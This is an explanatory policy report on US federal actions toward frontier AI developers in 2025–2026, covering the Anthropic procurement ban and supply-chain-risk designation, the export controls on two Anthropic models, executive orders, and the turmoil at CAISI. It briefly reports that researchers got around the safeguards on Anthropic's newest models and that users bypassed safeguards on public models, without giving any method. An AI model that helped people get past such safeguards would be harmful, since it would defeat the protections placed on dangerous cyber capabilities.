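# US National Strategy on AI and Security, and the Effect of Inconsistent Policy on AI Developers

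## What the federal government can do to an AI developer

The United States has no general federal law on how companies develop or release artificial intelligence. Presidents, cabinet departments and courts have made policy on AI and national security mostly by using older powers over government purchasing, exports and military supply. That policy has changed direction several times since January 2025. People in Washington and in the industry disagree about whether the federal government has a national strategy, meaning stated goals and the means, responsibilities and decision process for reaching them. They also disagree about how abrupt policy changes affect the companies that build the most capable models.

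Those companies are usually called frontier AI developers. The best-known American ones are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, which SpaceX now owns. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, defines frontier models as the most advanced general-purpose models, which are trained on large datasets and have many uses.

A developer commits money years before it knows what it will get in return. It needs specialised chips, buildings to house them and electricity to run them, and a large data centre with its own power supply usually takes years to plan and build. Training a model takes months more. If a rule changes partway through, the company cannot undo much of this cheaply. Investors carry part of the risk. The law professor Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that Amazon is both a major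 investor in Anthropic and a supplier of its computing power. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Anthropic had filed on the 26th to sell shares to the public. The filing, called an S-1, has to set out the risks the company sees.

Governments watch these models partly because they can be used to find and exploit weaknesses in software. According to the House Republican Policy Committee (2026), the most capable ones can find unknown software flaws, write working attacks on them and carry out complex operations with little human help. The same skill can be used to repair software or break into it, so it matters who has it first. In June 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself* reported that the White House hoped American firms and agencies would patch as many flaws as possible before adversaries had similar tools. Estimates at the time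 put China's leading models three to eight months behind.

The armed forces are also users, and have reportedly applied Claude, Anthropic's family of models, to intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. Until early 2026 Anthropic supplied the only AI system that could operate in the Pentagon's classified cloud, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk*. That dependence gave the Pentagon good reason to care about Anthropic's terms.

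### Buying and refusing to buy

Each agency chooses its suppliers under procurement rules that Congress sets. The most important buyer of frontier AI is the Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which has also called itself the Department of War since 2025. In July 2025 it signed contracts of up to $200 million each with four AI companies, including Anthropic. The General Services Administration (GSA) runs government-wide contracts that other agencies order from.

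The president can also order every federal agency to stop using a developer's products. Donald Trump did so on 27 February 2026, after Anthropic had asked for limits on the Pentagon's use of Claude for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. GSA then dropped the company from its contracts. A supplier in that position can sue in federal district court under the Constitution or the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how agencies make decisions. Anthropic sued on 9 March, and a judge in California temporarily blocked the directive on 26 March, about four weeks after Trump issued it.

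Federal sales are small relative to Anthropic's total revenue. The Congressional Research Service compares the $200 million ceiling with the company's run-rate revenue (a yearly figure projected from current sales), which was $14 billion in February 2026 and more than $47 billion in May. The broader risk is losing customers who themselves sell to the government. According to early reports, some defence contractors dropped Claude after the February announcement, while others waited to see how the dispute would end.

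### Supply-chain-risk designation

A supply-chain-risk designation is a finding that a supplier endangers national security. It lets the government bar the supplier's products from certain federal work. Two statutes authorize the designation, and the Pentagon used both against Anthropic.

The first, section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, is for the Pentagon's use. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Anthropic supply chain risk designation takes effect* (2026) explains that it covers only the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. The secretary must find in writing that the step is necessary and no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and must notify the relevant committees of Congress. To limit disclosure as well, the secretary must also find that disclosing the information would be more dangerous than withholding it, according to another law firm, Goodwin (2026).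 A supplier can challenge the decision in a district court.

Section 4713 of title 41, which dates from 2018, is available to agency heads generally. It covers danger from "any person", not just an adversary. The agency head must make the same two findings. The agency head must also normally give the supplier notice and a chance to respond before acting, but may postpone these steps when "an urgent national security interest" requires immediate action. The supplier then has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, and the statute allows no other challenge. The D.C. Circuit described this procedure in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

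Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic at Risk of Huawei-Like Ban After Pentagon Punishment* (2026) cites contracting specialists who said no American company had received such a designation before. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced it on the day of the president's ban. The courts took six to seven months to rule, and they split. On 27 August the California judge struck down the section 3252 designation, finding, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*, that it was retaliation for public criticism. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the section 4713 designation by two votes to one. Anthropic has asked for a rehearing. The full court had not decided by 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* (Morse, 2026) predicted that it would probably agree to one.

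The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems, but the California ruling bars it from enforcing the wider boycott Hegseth announced, under which no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic.

### Export control and the deemed export

An export control forbids supplying a product or technology to foreigners without a government licence. Congress delegated the power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the system. Much of the system relies on a public list of controlled items. BIS can act more quickly by sending a single company a confidential "is informed" letter, which immediately requires it to get a licence for something it supplies. BIS does not have to consult the public first, and it had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, as Rozenshtein points out. In April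 2025, Nvidia, the largest AI chipmaker, told investors that its H20 chip was subject to a new licence requirement. In July it said the government would grant the licences after all.

Some transfers inside the United States count as exports too. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign national in California, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country, a "deemed export". The concept fits an engineer who reads source code, but it is much less clear that it fits a customer who types a question into a chatbot, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. The customer gets an answer but never sees the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the working model. In 2016 BIS wrote that potential access to technology is not a release of it. Its rules also exclude object code, the form of a program that a machine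 runs, from the deemed-export definition, although a determined engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

Commerce would most likely reply that access can, over time, give away much of what the weights contain through distillation, in which a rival sends a model a huge number of questions and trains a copy on the answers. Loveless makes a different case for the government in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*: export controls have always covered intangible technology, and a cautious official stops the transfer first and settles the technical merits later. This is a decent argument for acting quickly, but it assumes that there was an export to stop. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring foreign remote access under the export laws, which suggests that the laws did not already plainly cover it.

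Commerce first used the power on an AI model on 12 June 2026. Amazon's security researchers had reportedly found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Commerce sent its letter after what *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser 2026) calls a 24-hour scramble. The letter required a licence for any foreign national, anywhere, to access the models. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it shut both models off for everyone.

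Courts can review such a letter only on limited grounds, because the 2018 act exempts decisions under it from most of the Administrative Procedure Act. A challenger must argue that Commerce exceeded its legal powers or violated the Constitution. One of Anthropic's customers filed such a suit on 23 June, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

### Executive orders

An executive order is a directive from the president to federal agencies. It needs no vote or public comment and can take effect as soon as it is signed. The same president or a later one can revoke it just as quickly. Trump revoked Joe Biden's order on AI safety on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term.

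An executive order cannot by itself impose duties on a private company, so the president needs a statute. The obvious candidate is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which gives the president powers over private industry for national defence. Biden used it to make AI developers disclose information. The Trump administration threatened to use it against Anthropic in February 2026 and then apparently dropped the threat, according to the legal publication Lawfare. The administration had still not invoked the act in July, when Axios published *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026).

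Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, requires very little of AI developers. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to design a voluntary framework for models with advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. Developers may then give the government access to a qualifying model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. One clause bars reading the framework as authority for compulsory licensing. Another says that no one gains a right to enforce the order in court, so a developer that hands over a model could not use the order to make officials keep to the 30-day limit.

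The White House cancelled the signing of an earlier draft of this text about three hours before the ceremony, when some company executives were already in the air (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026, *AI Governance by Phone Call*).

### Ownership stakes and voluntary agreements

The government can become a part-owner of a company. In August 2025 it took roughly a tenth of the chipmaker Intel by turning grants it had already awarded into shares. The White House and the Commerce Department can negotiate such a deal in weeks, but they need the company's consent and money that Congress has appropriated. Courts are seldom involved, because a company that has signed a deal has little reason to sue.

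Agreements that involve no money are easier still. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, has signed agreements with frontier developers to examine models before release. On 29 September 2026, Trump signed another executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), and announced an accord on safeguards with six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

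The accord commits the six companies to internal controls and independent audits. It is "morally binding", in a phrase quoted in Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Courts cannot enforce it, so a company that broke its word would mainly risk official displeasure. The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies agreed to form internal safety-monitoring teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The auditors still have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) observes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

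### Informal pressure

AI developers have strong reason to avoid displeasing officials who control contracts and export licences. In spring 2026 Anthropic wanted to let more companies use an early version of Mythos. The White House refused and Anthropic complied, although the commentator thezvi, in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, doubted that officials had any legal standing to refuse. In late June the administration pressed OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to a small group of approved partners, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). In July, however, the White House said that it had neither approved nor disapproved OpenAI's decision to release a model, Axios reported.

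Federal officials can apply this kind of pressure with a phone call, which may leave no written decision for a judge to examine. PYMNTS reported that industry representatives were wary of even asking what the policy was, because they feared the government might respond with an export control.

### Congress, and the sequence of events

Congress wrote the statutes behind most of these powers and can rewrite them, withhold money or question officials under oath. It is the slowest actor, because a bill must pass both chambers and then get the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections of 3 November 2026 and take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda.

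| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | Trump revokes Biden's executive order on AI safety | PYMNTS |
| April 2025 | Commerce requires licences for sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China | Nvidia |
| 13 May 2025 | Commerce announces the end of Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, which capped chip exports by country and would have controlled model weights | Harvard Law Review |
| July 2025 | The administration agrees to license H20 sales | Nvidia |
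| 23 July 2025 | The White House publishes its AI Action Plan | White House |
| 27 February 2026 | Trump orders agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology; Hegseth announces the supply-chain-risk designation | Congressional Research Service |
| 26 March 2026 | A California judge temporarily blocks the ban and the section 3252 designation | Congressional Research Service |
| 21 May 2026 | The White House cancels the signing of an AI security order | Frazier and Rozenshtein |
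| 2 June 2026 | Trump signs Executive Order 14409 | Federal Register |
| 12 June 2026 | Commerce restricts foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5; Anthropic shuts both off | Congressional Research Service |
| 26 June 2026 | OpenAI says the administration will decide who first gets its newest model | PYMNTS |
| 30 June 2026 | Commerce lifts the restrictions on Anthropic's models | Congressional Research Service |
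| 27 August 2026 | The California judge strikes down the section 3252 designation | Congressional Research Service |
| 25 September 2026 | The appeals court in Washington upholds the section 4713 designation | D.C. Circuit |
| 29 September 2026 | Trump signs the "super intelligence" order; six companies join the White House accord | Robles |
| 26 October 2026 | Anthropic files its S-1 | Fortune |
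| 3 November 2026 | Democrats win both houses of Congress in the midterms | WilmerHale |
| 3 December 2026 | The six companies accept the accord's first deadlines | Stan |

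## The view that the United States has a strategy

The Trump administration's case rests on six documents it issued between July 2025 and August 2026. Their common aim is to keep the United States ahead of China in AI by building quickly, regulating lightly and controlling only the most dangerous capabilities. The White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025) defines a strategy as "a concrete, realistic plan that explains the essential connection between ends and means".

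### The AI Action Plan

On 23 January 2025, three days after his inauguration, Trump ordered his staff to write a plan for American dominance in AI. The White House published the plan, *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), six months later. Its signatories were Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser; David Sacks, his adviser on AI; and Marco Rubio, in his role as national security adviser.

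The plan has three pillars. The first, innovation, is mostly about removing regulation and getting companies, agencies and the armed forces to use AI sooner. The second, infrastructure, covers data centres, chip factories and enough electricity for both. The third, diplomacy and security, calls for American firms to sell AI to allies and for the government to keep advanced chips and chip-making equipment away from adversaries. AI Law Wiki's *America's AI Action Plan* counts 90 actions in all.

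Many of the actions name a lead agency, and several directly concern frontier developers. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, is to work with developers to evaluate their models for national security risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The Department of Homeland Security is to set up a centre to share information about threats to AI systems. Commerce is to look into chips that can verify their location, and to assemble export packages that combine American chips, models and software. The Pentagon is to negotiate priority access to commercial computing power in a national emergency, which could greatly affect a developer that rents the same machines.

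The White House wrote that the choice between an open and a closed release of a model was "fundamentally up to the developer".

All of these actions are recommendations. The plan has no due dates or cost estimates, so it is hard to say that any agency is late. Some work started quickly. Commerce asked companies for export proposals in October 2025, and in November the administration began the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department programme that applies AI to science. An executive order on a national policy framework for AI followed in December, and a legislative proposal in March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki. The threat-sharing centre seems to have moved more slowly, since officials were still describing it in August 2026 as something the plan called for.

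Business groups liked the plan, and the White House collected their statements, including one from Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, who praised its clear mission. The statements date from the week of publication, well before the disputes of 2026. *The AI Action Plan* (2025), a paper from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, describes an executive-led strategy that relies very little on Congress. This let the White House move fast, but it also means a president can drop most of the plan without a vote.

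### AI in the National Security Strategy

The National Security Strategy followed in November 2025. It is mainly a foreign policy document, and AI appears in it only briefly. The White House lists five core interests abroad, one of which is that American technology and standards, particularly in AI, biotechnology and quantum computing, should "drive the world forward". It also promises research on military AI and promises cheap energy to support the American lead. None of the passages on AI gives an agency a task or a deadline.

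In August 2026, the president's science office added more detail in a companion document that Congress requires. The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026) makes AI and autonomy one of three priority areas for battlefield dominance, along with undersea warfare and space. It also lists artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people across most kinds of work, as a possible source of "fundamentally new opportunities and threats". The office acknowledges that nobody knows the timing or the security consequences of some of these technologies. It aims to lead in developing them so that a foreign breakthrough is less likely to take the country by surprise.

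### The Pentagon's January memo

The Department of War (2026) set far more deadlines. In a memo of 9 January 2026, Hegseth ordered the armed forces to become "AI-first" and started seven "Pace-Setting Projects". One tests new ways of fighting with AI-enabled weapons. Another builds AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, to help commanders plan campaigns and choose targets. A third, GenAI.mil, gives commercial models to the department's three million military and civilian staff. The rest cover simulation, intelligence, deterrence and office work.

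Each project has a single leader, who must show progress to the deputy secretary every month and give a first demonstration within six months, by 9 July. Every military department and combatant command had 30 days to name at least three more projects of its own.

Two of Hegseth's instructions matter most to AI companies. Suppliers must be able to get their latest models to the Pentagon within 30 days of public release, and this is to be a main criterion in future purchases. Within 180 days, by 8 July, every Pentagon contract for AI services was to allow "any lawful use". This conflicted with the limits Anthropic wanted on military use of Claude. Hegseth also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the degree to which a model does what people intend.

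Parts of this programme clearly exist. GenAI.mil opened on 9 December 2025, a month before the memo, with tools from Google's Gemini (Arroyo, 2025, *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform*). The Pentagon's AI office, the CDAO, has a named official in charge of carrying out the seven projects, and the Department of the Navy has since adopted its own strategy for an "AI-first" fleet. It is harder for outsiders to judge whether the projects met their July date, because the memo provides for monthly internal reports but not public ones.

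### The June 2026 order and its voluntary vetting process

Executive Order 14409 is mostly about cyber defence. Trump gave several agencies until 2 July 2026, 30 days from signing, to start protecting government systems against AI-assisted attacks. The Treasury was to form a clearinghouse where companies and agencies would coordinate the search for software flaws and the release of patches. The White House budget office had the same 30 days to find out whether existing grants could pay for research on detecting such flaws.

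The section on frontier models had a deadline of 60 days, or 1 August. In the Federal Register text, the process begins with a classified test of how well a model can carry out cyber operations. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop the test and the threshold at which the NSA's director can designate a model as a "covered frontier model".

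A developer can ask for a decision while it is still building a model. During the government's access period of up to 30 days, officials must protect the developer's confidential information and intellectual property. Officials and the developer together choose the other trusted partners, aiming to protect critical infrastructure such as hospitals, banks and utilities.

The order leaves a lot open for a company planning a launch. Its 30-day limit covers only the government's time with the model. The order does not limit how long trusted partners can have the model before public release, or specify what happens if officials dislike what they find. A classified process sets the threshold, and agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a developer cannot tell from the published text whether its next model will qualify and has to ask.

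The terms had also changed a good deal in the weeks before signing. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm, the draft that the White House shelved in May allowed up to 90 days of government access. Some people in the industry had wanted 14. The signed version also added the commerce secretary to the list of officials to consult. Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) notes that the two texts were otherwise nearly identical. Supporters of the administration can fairly take the shorter access period as evidence that it listens to companies. But the access period was the most important number in the order, and a company that had planned around the May draft would have been wrong about it by two months.

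The June restrictions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's newest models came weeks before agencies were due to finish designing the framework.

### What became of Biden's memorandum

In October 2024 Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI, the White House's *Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. Its full title also lists the use of AI for national security and safe and trustworthy systems as goals. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI but left the memorandum formally in place for more than sixteen months afterward, then replaced it in June 2026 with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026).

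The new memorandum has four pillars: adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. Under these, agencies should get the best commercial models quickly, adapt them to their missions, make sure they are reliable, and use them lawfully. Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive on autonomous weapons, and gave other officials the same time to write rules for AI in national security systems and a plan for secure computing facilities. Within 120 days, agencies were to speed up purchases from several suppliers, help companies protect their models from theft and distillation, and produce a joint strategy for managing AI risks. Trump also ordered a reserve of outside AI experts the government could call on.

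The memorandum doesn't name any company, but some of it reads like a response to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. One passage requires agencies to ensure that no supplier can disable or restrict an AI system that American forces depend on. Another requires them to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that show a repeated "pattern of conduct" contrary to the memorandum's policies. Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year. The White House did not define a pattern of conduct, so suppliers have to guess how many refusals would count. Even so, they can plan around a written rule with a waiver process more easily than around an announcement on social media.

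All the memorandum's deadlines had passed by the end of October 2026. Much of the required work is internal or classified, including an entire annex, which limits what a supplier can learn from it. OODA Loop's *The AI National Security Memorandum Strengthens U.S. Competitive Edge*, a favourable analysis, argues that critics have overlooked the memorandum's larger purpose of staying ahead in AI while protecting the most important capabilities.

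### How officials answer the charge of inconsistency

Officials often say they are changing policy to fix what they inherited. The memorandum begins with the claim that earlier administrations imposed "undue bureaucracy" and made the armed forces dependent on single suppliers. This reasoning explains why Trump cancelled Biden's policies, but not why his administration reversed its own, as it did with Nvidia's H20 chip between April and July 2025.

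They also treat flexibility as an advantage. The first national asset in the White House list is a "still nimble political system that can course correct". This view has some merit, because models can gain dangerous new abilities within months, and a government that could not change its policy would soon have the wrong rules.

Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, said on 30 June 2026 that the government and AI companies were working together as never before. The Commerce Department lifted its restrictions on Anthropic's models the same day. Wiles may well have been right about the amount of contact, since few industries can have met with the White House so often in one month. But a company can talk to officials every day without knowing which rule will apply to its next model, and it may talk to them that often because it has no other way to find out.

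The best argument that the administration has a strategy is that its goals have stayed the same while its tools have changed. Trump called for American dominance in AI in January 2025, and officials have repeated that aim in some form in every major document since. That is more continuity than critics usually admit. Whether it amounts to a strategy depends on how much a government has to decide in advance about how it will reach its goals, and there is a public standard for that.

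### The GAO yardstick

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programmes for Congress. In February 2004 one of its directors told a House subcommittee what a good national strategy should contain (Yim 2004, *Combating Terrorism*). GAO had found no accepted standard, so it drew up six characteristics from statutes, research on planning and the advice of national commissions. It then graded seven strategies that the Bush administration had written after the attacks of 11 September 2001 on whether they addressed, partly addressed or did not address each characteristic.

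The seven strategies scored poorly against GAO's six characteristics. None fully covered resources or implementation, and the 2002 National Security Strategy failed five of the six characteristics and partly met the other. GAO also said that the list was not binding and that a broad strategy could reasonably have fewer details than a narrow one. The same modest expectations should therefore apply to the Trump documents.

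The documents do best on purpose and scope. They state why the administration wrote them and what they cover, and the June memorandum defines eleven terms. GAO also wanted to know how a strategy's authors had worked and whom they had consulted, but the Action Plan offers little on this beyond three signatures.

**Problem and risk assessment.** The documents describe a real problem, with rivals investing heavily in AI and trying to steal American technology. The Action Plan usefully adds that dangers in American frontier models are a preview of what adversaries will soon have. But GAO asked for an analysis of threats and weaknesses, and the public texts mostly just list them. The clearest comparison of risks in any of the texts is Hegseth's claim that moving slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment, and he gave no evidence for it. Some of the analysis may be classified, but GAO thought a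 public version should at least describe such work in broad terms.

The Action Plan divides one large goal into three pillars, 30 headings and dozens of actions, the kind of hierarchy GAO had in mind. It does not rank the headings, an omission GAO had criticised in an earlier strategy on money laundering. The Pentagon's memo is much stronger on goals and measures, with dates, usage figures and a 30-day target for new models. The June order has dates but few measures, and it would be hard to show that anyone had failed to follow its instruction to take "appropriate and expeditious action" on cyber defence.

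The larger gap is that nobody has defined winning. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (May 2026) gives analysts a way to compare countries on science, skilled people, governance and the economy. It does not assess current policy, but the White House could use a similar method to decide whether the plan is working.

Some of the goals also conflict. The Action Plan calls for selling American AI to every willing ally and for strong export controls on sensitive technology. A frontier model can be both the country's best export and a serious security risk, and the plan has no rule for deciding which matters more.

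**Resources** are the weakest area, as they were for the Bush strategies. The Pentagon's memo names two funding sources, the 2025 budget law known as the One Big Beautiful Bill and a reserve fund, but gives no amounts. The June order and memorandum depend on what Congress appropriates. The August science strategy works alongside a separate memo on research budgets for fiscal year 2028, so its priorities could at least influence spending.

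Most of the money for the strategy is supposed to come from companies. Hegseth counted on the "hundreds of billions" that private investors are putting into AI, and the White House acknowledges that companies have capabilities the government lacks. Relying on companies spares taxpayers a large expense, but it also makes the strategy depend on firms that can delay a data centre or build it abroad if they do not trust the rules. Under GAO's test, a strategy should discuss which incentives and regulations would get private organisations to contribute. The Action Plan does this for electricity and permits, offering faster approvals and federal land, but it has no such discussion for the risk that Washington will restrict a finished model.

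**Roles and coordination.** Many of the plan's actions have a lead agency, which is an improvement on the 2002 National Security Strategy, but the roles have shifted. In July 2025 the White House put CAISI in charge of evaluating frontier models for security risks. In June 2026 it gave the decision on cyber-capable models to the NSA and required only that CAISI's parent agency be consulted. The plan assigned the sharing of information on AI threats to Homeland Security, yet the Treasury leads the new clearinghouse for software flaws. Each choice is defensible. The NSA, for example, knows far more about offensive hacking than Commerce does. But developers have had to build relations with a new set of officials within a year.

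GAO also wanted a way to settle disputes between agencies, and the public documents do not name anyone to do this. The number of instructions adds to the problem. For a September 2025 review of federal AI requirements, GAO examined five laws, six executive orders and three sets of guidance.

**Integration and implementation.** On paper the documents fit together reasonably well. Hegseth's memo builds on the Action Plan, the Navy has followed the Pentagon, and the science strategy refers to both the plan and the National Security Strategy. The June memorandum also requires agencies to review their guidance every year. GAO stressed that a strategy improves only if the people who carry it out report what they learn. In *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), GAO told agencies, which had reportedly more than doubled their use of AI between 2023 and 2024, to start collecting and applying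 lessons from their purchases.

The documents are a much poorer guide to the powers that officials have used against American developers. Hegseth announced Anthropic's supply-chain-risk designation seven weeks after issuing a strategy memo that contains nothing about such designations. Commerce restricted access to Anthropic's models ten days after Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which does not mention export controls. A company that had read both documents and complied with every provision that applied to it would have had no warning of either action.

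## The view that policy is improvised and that this is itself a risk

The people who call American AI policy improvised include a libertarian who usually argues against technology regulation, a liberal think tank that wants more of it, former officials, a software trade group and members of Congress from both parties. Several accept that the government may have to restrict a dangerous model, and some accept that it may have had good reason to do so in June 2026. They object to how officials make these decisions, but they disagree about whether the solution is a plan, a process, more expertise or a law.

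### What the critics think is missing

Matthew Ferren, a former Pentagon cyber strategist now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the administration lacks a plan. He argues that AI will favour defenders over hackers only if a great many defenders have the best tools, and that giving defenders these tools is worthwhile even if some attackers get them too. He says the White House abruptly reversed course after reports that outsiders had got into restricted models and that users could sometimes bypass the safeguards on public ones. He wants officials and developers to decide together when to restrict a capability, and to do it "transparently and consistently".

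Rasser puts more weight on process, arguing that the government has no trusted way to check a security claim about a model and choose a proportionate response. His argument does not depend on Commerce having been wrong or vindictive in June. He says it remains unclear whether anyone independent confirmed Amazon's claims about Anthropic's models. His case for a statutory review agency includes a reply to the common objection that AI companies would capture any agency set up to oversee them. He says such capture has already happened if one company's unverified claim can take another company's product off the market.

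Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group whose members include leading AI companies, also wants a formal process. He told Politico that the industry hoped to avoid one-off licences for each release, PYMNTS reported. His members would gain from quick and predictable approvals, but software companies seldom ask the federal government for more procedure. Some people in the industry reportedly missed the regulation they had under Biden.

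Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, blames a lack of expertise. He said officials had dismissed the risks of AI, so they hired no experts, made no preparations, and ended up with an "almost vibes-based system" for approving models. In late June he also said that the government had brought new releases almost to a halt, and that this did more damage than anything Biden had tried. Khan was defending the Biden administration's record, and his claim about releases was soon out of date. Commerce lifted its restrictions on Anthropic's models within days, and OpenAI was free to launch GPT-5.6 widely in July.

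Adam Thierer of the libertarian R Street Institute is mainly worried about the absence of law. In June he warned that "politically unfavored actors" could end up pulling a model off the world market late on a Friday afternoon. He also called the new vetting scheme "not voluntary at all", according to R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026). By August he was describing "arbitrary ad hoc governance", with no guidance from Congress and 1,800 bills in state legislatures, according to R Street Institute's *Washington's strategy to fight the threat of Chinese AI is still missing* (2026).

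The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, makes a very similar complaint in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Executive Order 14409 disclaims mandatory licensing, but the think tank argues that the June restrictions showed companies what could happen if they did not cooperate. It concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It wants Congress to give presidents a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to disclosure and review by the courts, though Thierer would probably favor a very different law.

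*As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported on 5 August that lawmakers were attacking the administration's "ad-hoc" AI strategy. Two days earlier, five Democratic senators led by Kirsten Gillibrand had called its approach "ad hoc and unpredictable" in a letter (U.S. Senate, 2026). The senators gave officials 30 days to say what standards they apply to a model, which laws they rely on, who decides and how a company can appeal, and in the longer run the senators want a statute.

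The senators wrote three months before the midterms, and Gillibrand separately called the policy "a disaster", but the complaint comes from both parties. In the spring, members of the U.S. House of Representatives asked for clear and consistent criteria after the White House reportedly opposed wider access to Mythos. In June, a bipartisan group questioned the legal basis of the export controls, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Republican Senator Ted Budd complained that month about the treatment of CAISI.

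### Staffing and expertise at CAISI

CAISI is where one would expect to find the government's experts on frontier models, but it has had trouble keeping a director. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, wrote to the commerce secretary that Collin Burns, a respected AI researcher, had lost the job in April after four days. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says the White House stepped in to remove him, partly because of its antipathy toward Anthropic, where he had worked. Mitchell's *SCOOP* gives a milder account, in which the Commerce Department chose Chris Fall for the post while Burns was still onboarding.

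The Commerce Department confirmed in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that Fall had resigned in July after about three months. Early reports suggested the administration would name a successor within weeks, but in November the centre still had no permanent director, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The head of NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI, was filling in.

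The administration has also made the centre's work less visible. On 5 May CAISI announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release, then deleted the announcement a few days later. Gold reports in *‘It feels like early COVID’* that the White House had asked for the deletion because the announcement would conflict with an executive order Trump planned to sign. CAISI was also told to stop communicating with the public and to stay out of meetings with other agencies.

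In June the administration reportedly stopped CAISI from publishing evaluations of frontier models. Budd (2026) asked the White House to reconsider, arguing that published findings help outside researchers and that CAISI's work had alerted American businesses to security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The ban was apparently not total, since CAISI and its British counterpart released a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, another Chinese model, in July. But Khanna complained that CAISI no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, a task the AI Action Plan had specifically given it.

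CAISI has about 30 staff. Congress gives it $10 million a year, and Transformer puts its 2026 funding at about $15 million, which includes half of a two-year loan. The British institute has about three times the staff and six to eight times the funding, depending on whether the loan is counted.

Khan's diagnosis is therefore only partly right. Transformer describes CAISI's staff as widely thought to be among the strongest technical people in Washington, and says the centre seems to have tested one of Anthropic's models days before Commerce restricted it. The results had little influence because nobody in the government or at the companies is legally required to listen to CAISI. In June, CAISI lacked authority more than knowledge, but a lack of authority can lead to a lack of knowledge if good people leave. In July Transformer identified Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, as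 CAISI's head of AI safety, and by late August Gold was describing his role there in the past tense.

A further reorganisation began in the autumn. The White House planned to move three of the centre's senior officials into its own offices, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. The centre also has a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In October, Trump made Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, his "AI czar".

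Some critics fear that officials closer to the president will soften or suppress the centre's findings. Others think the move could bring the centre more influence and money, ABC News reports.

### How unpredictable policy could make AI less safe

All of this could be merely expensive and annoying for the companies. The critics' larger claim is that it makes AI more dangerous. The senators' letter comes closest to a full version of the argument, which has six steps when combined with what others have written:

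1. Developers cannot tell what conduct will make the government act.
2. They therefore put effort into winning the favour of officials.
3. They have less reason to be candid about safety problems.
4. They hold models back, or hurry them out before the rules change.
5. Foreign customers turn to other suppliers.
6. AI ends up less safe than it would have been under a steadier policy.

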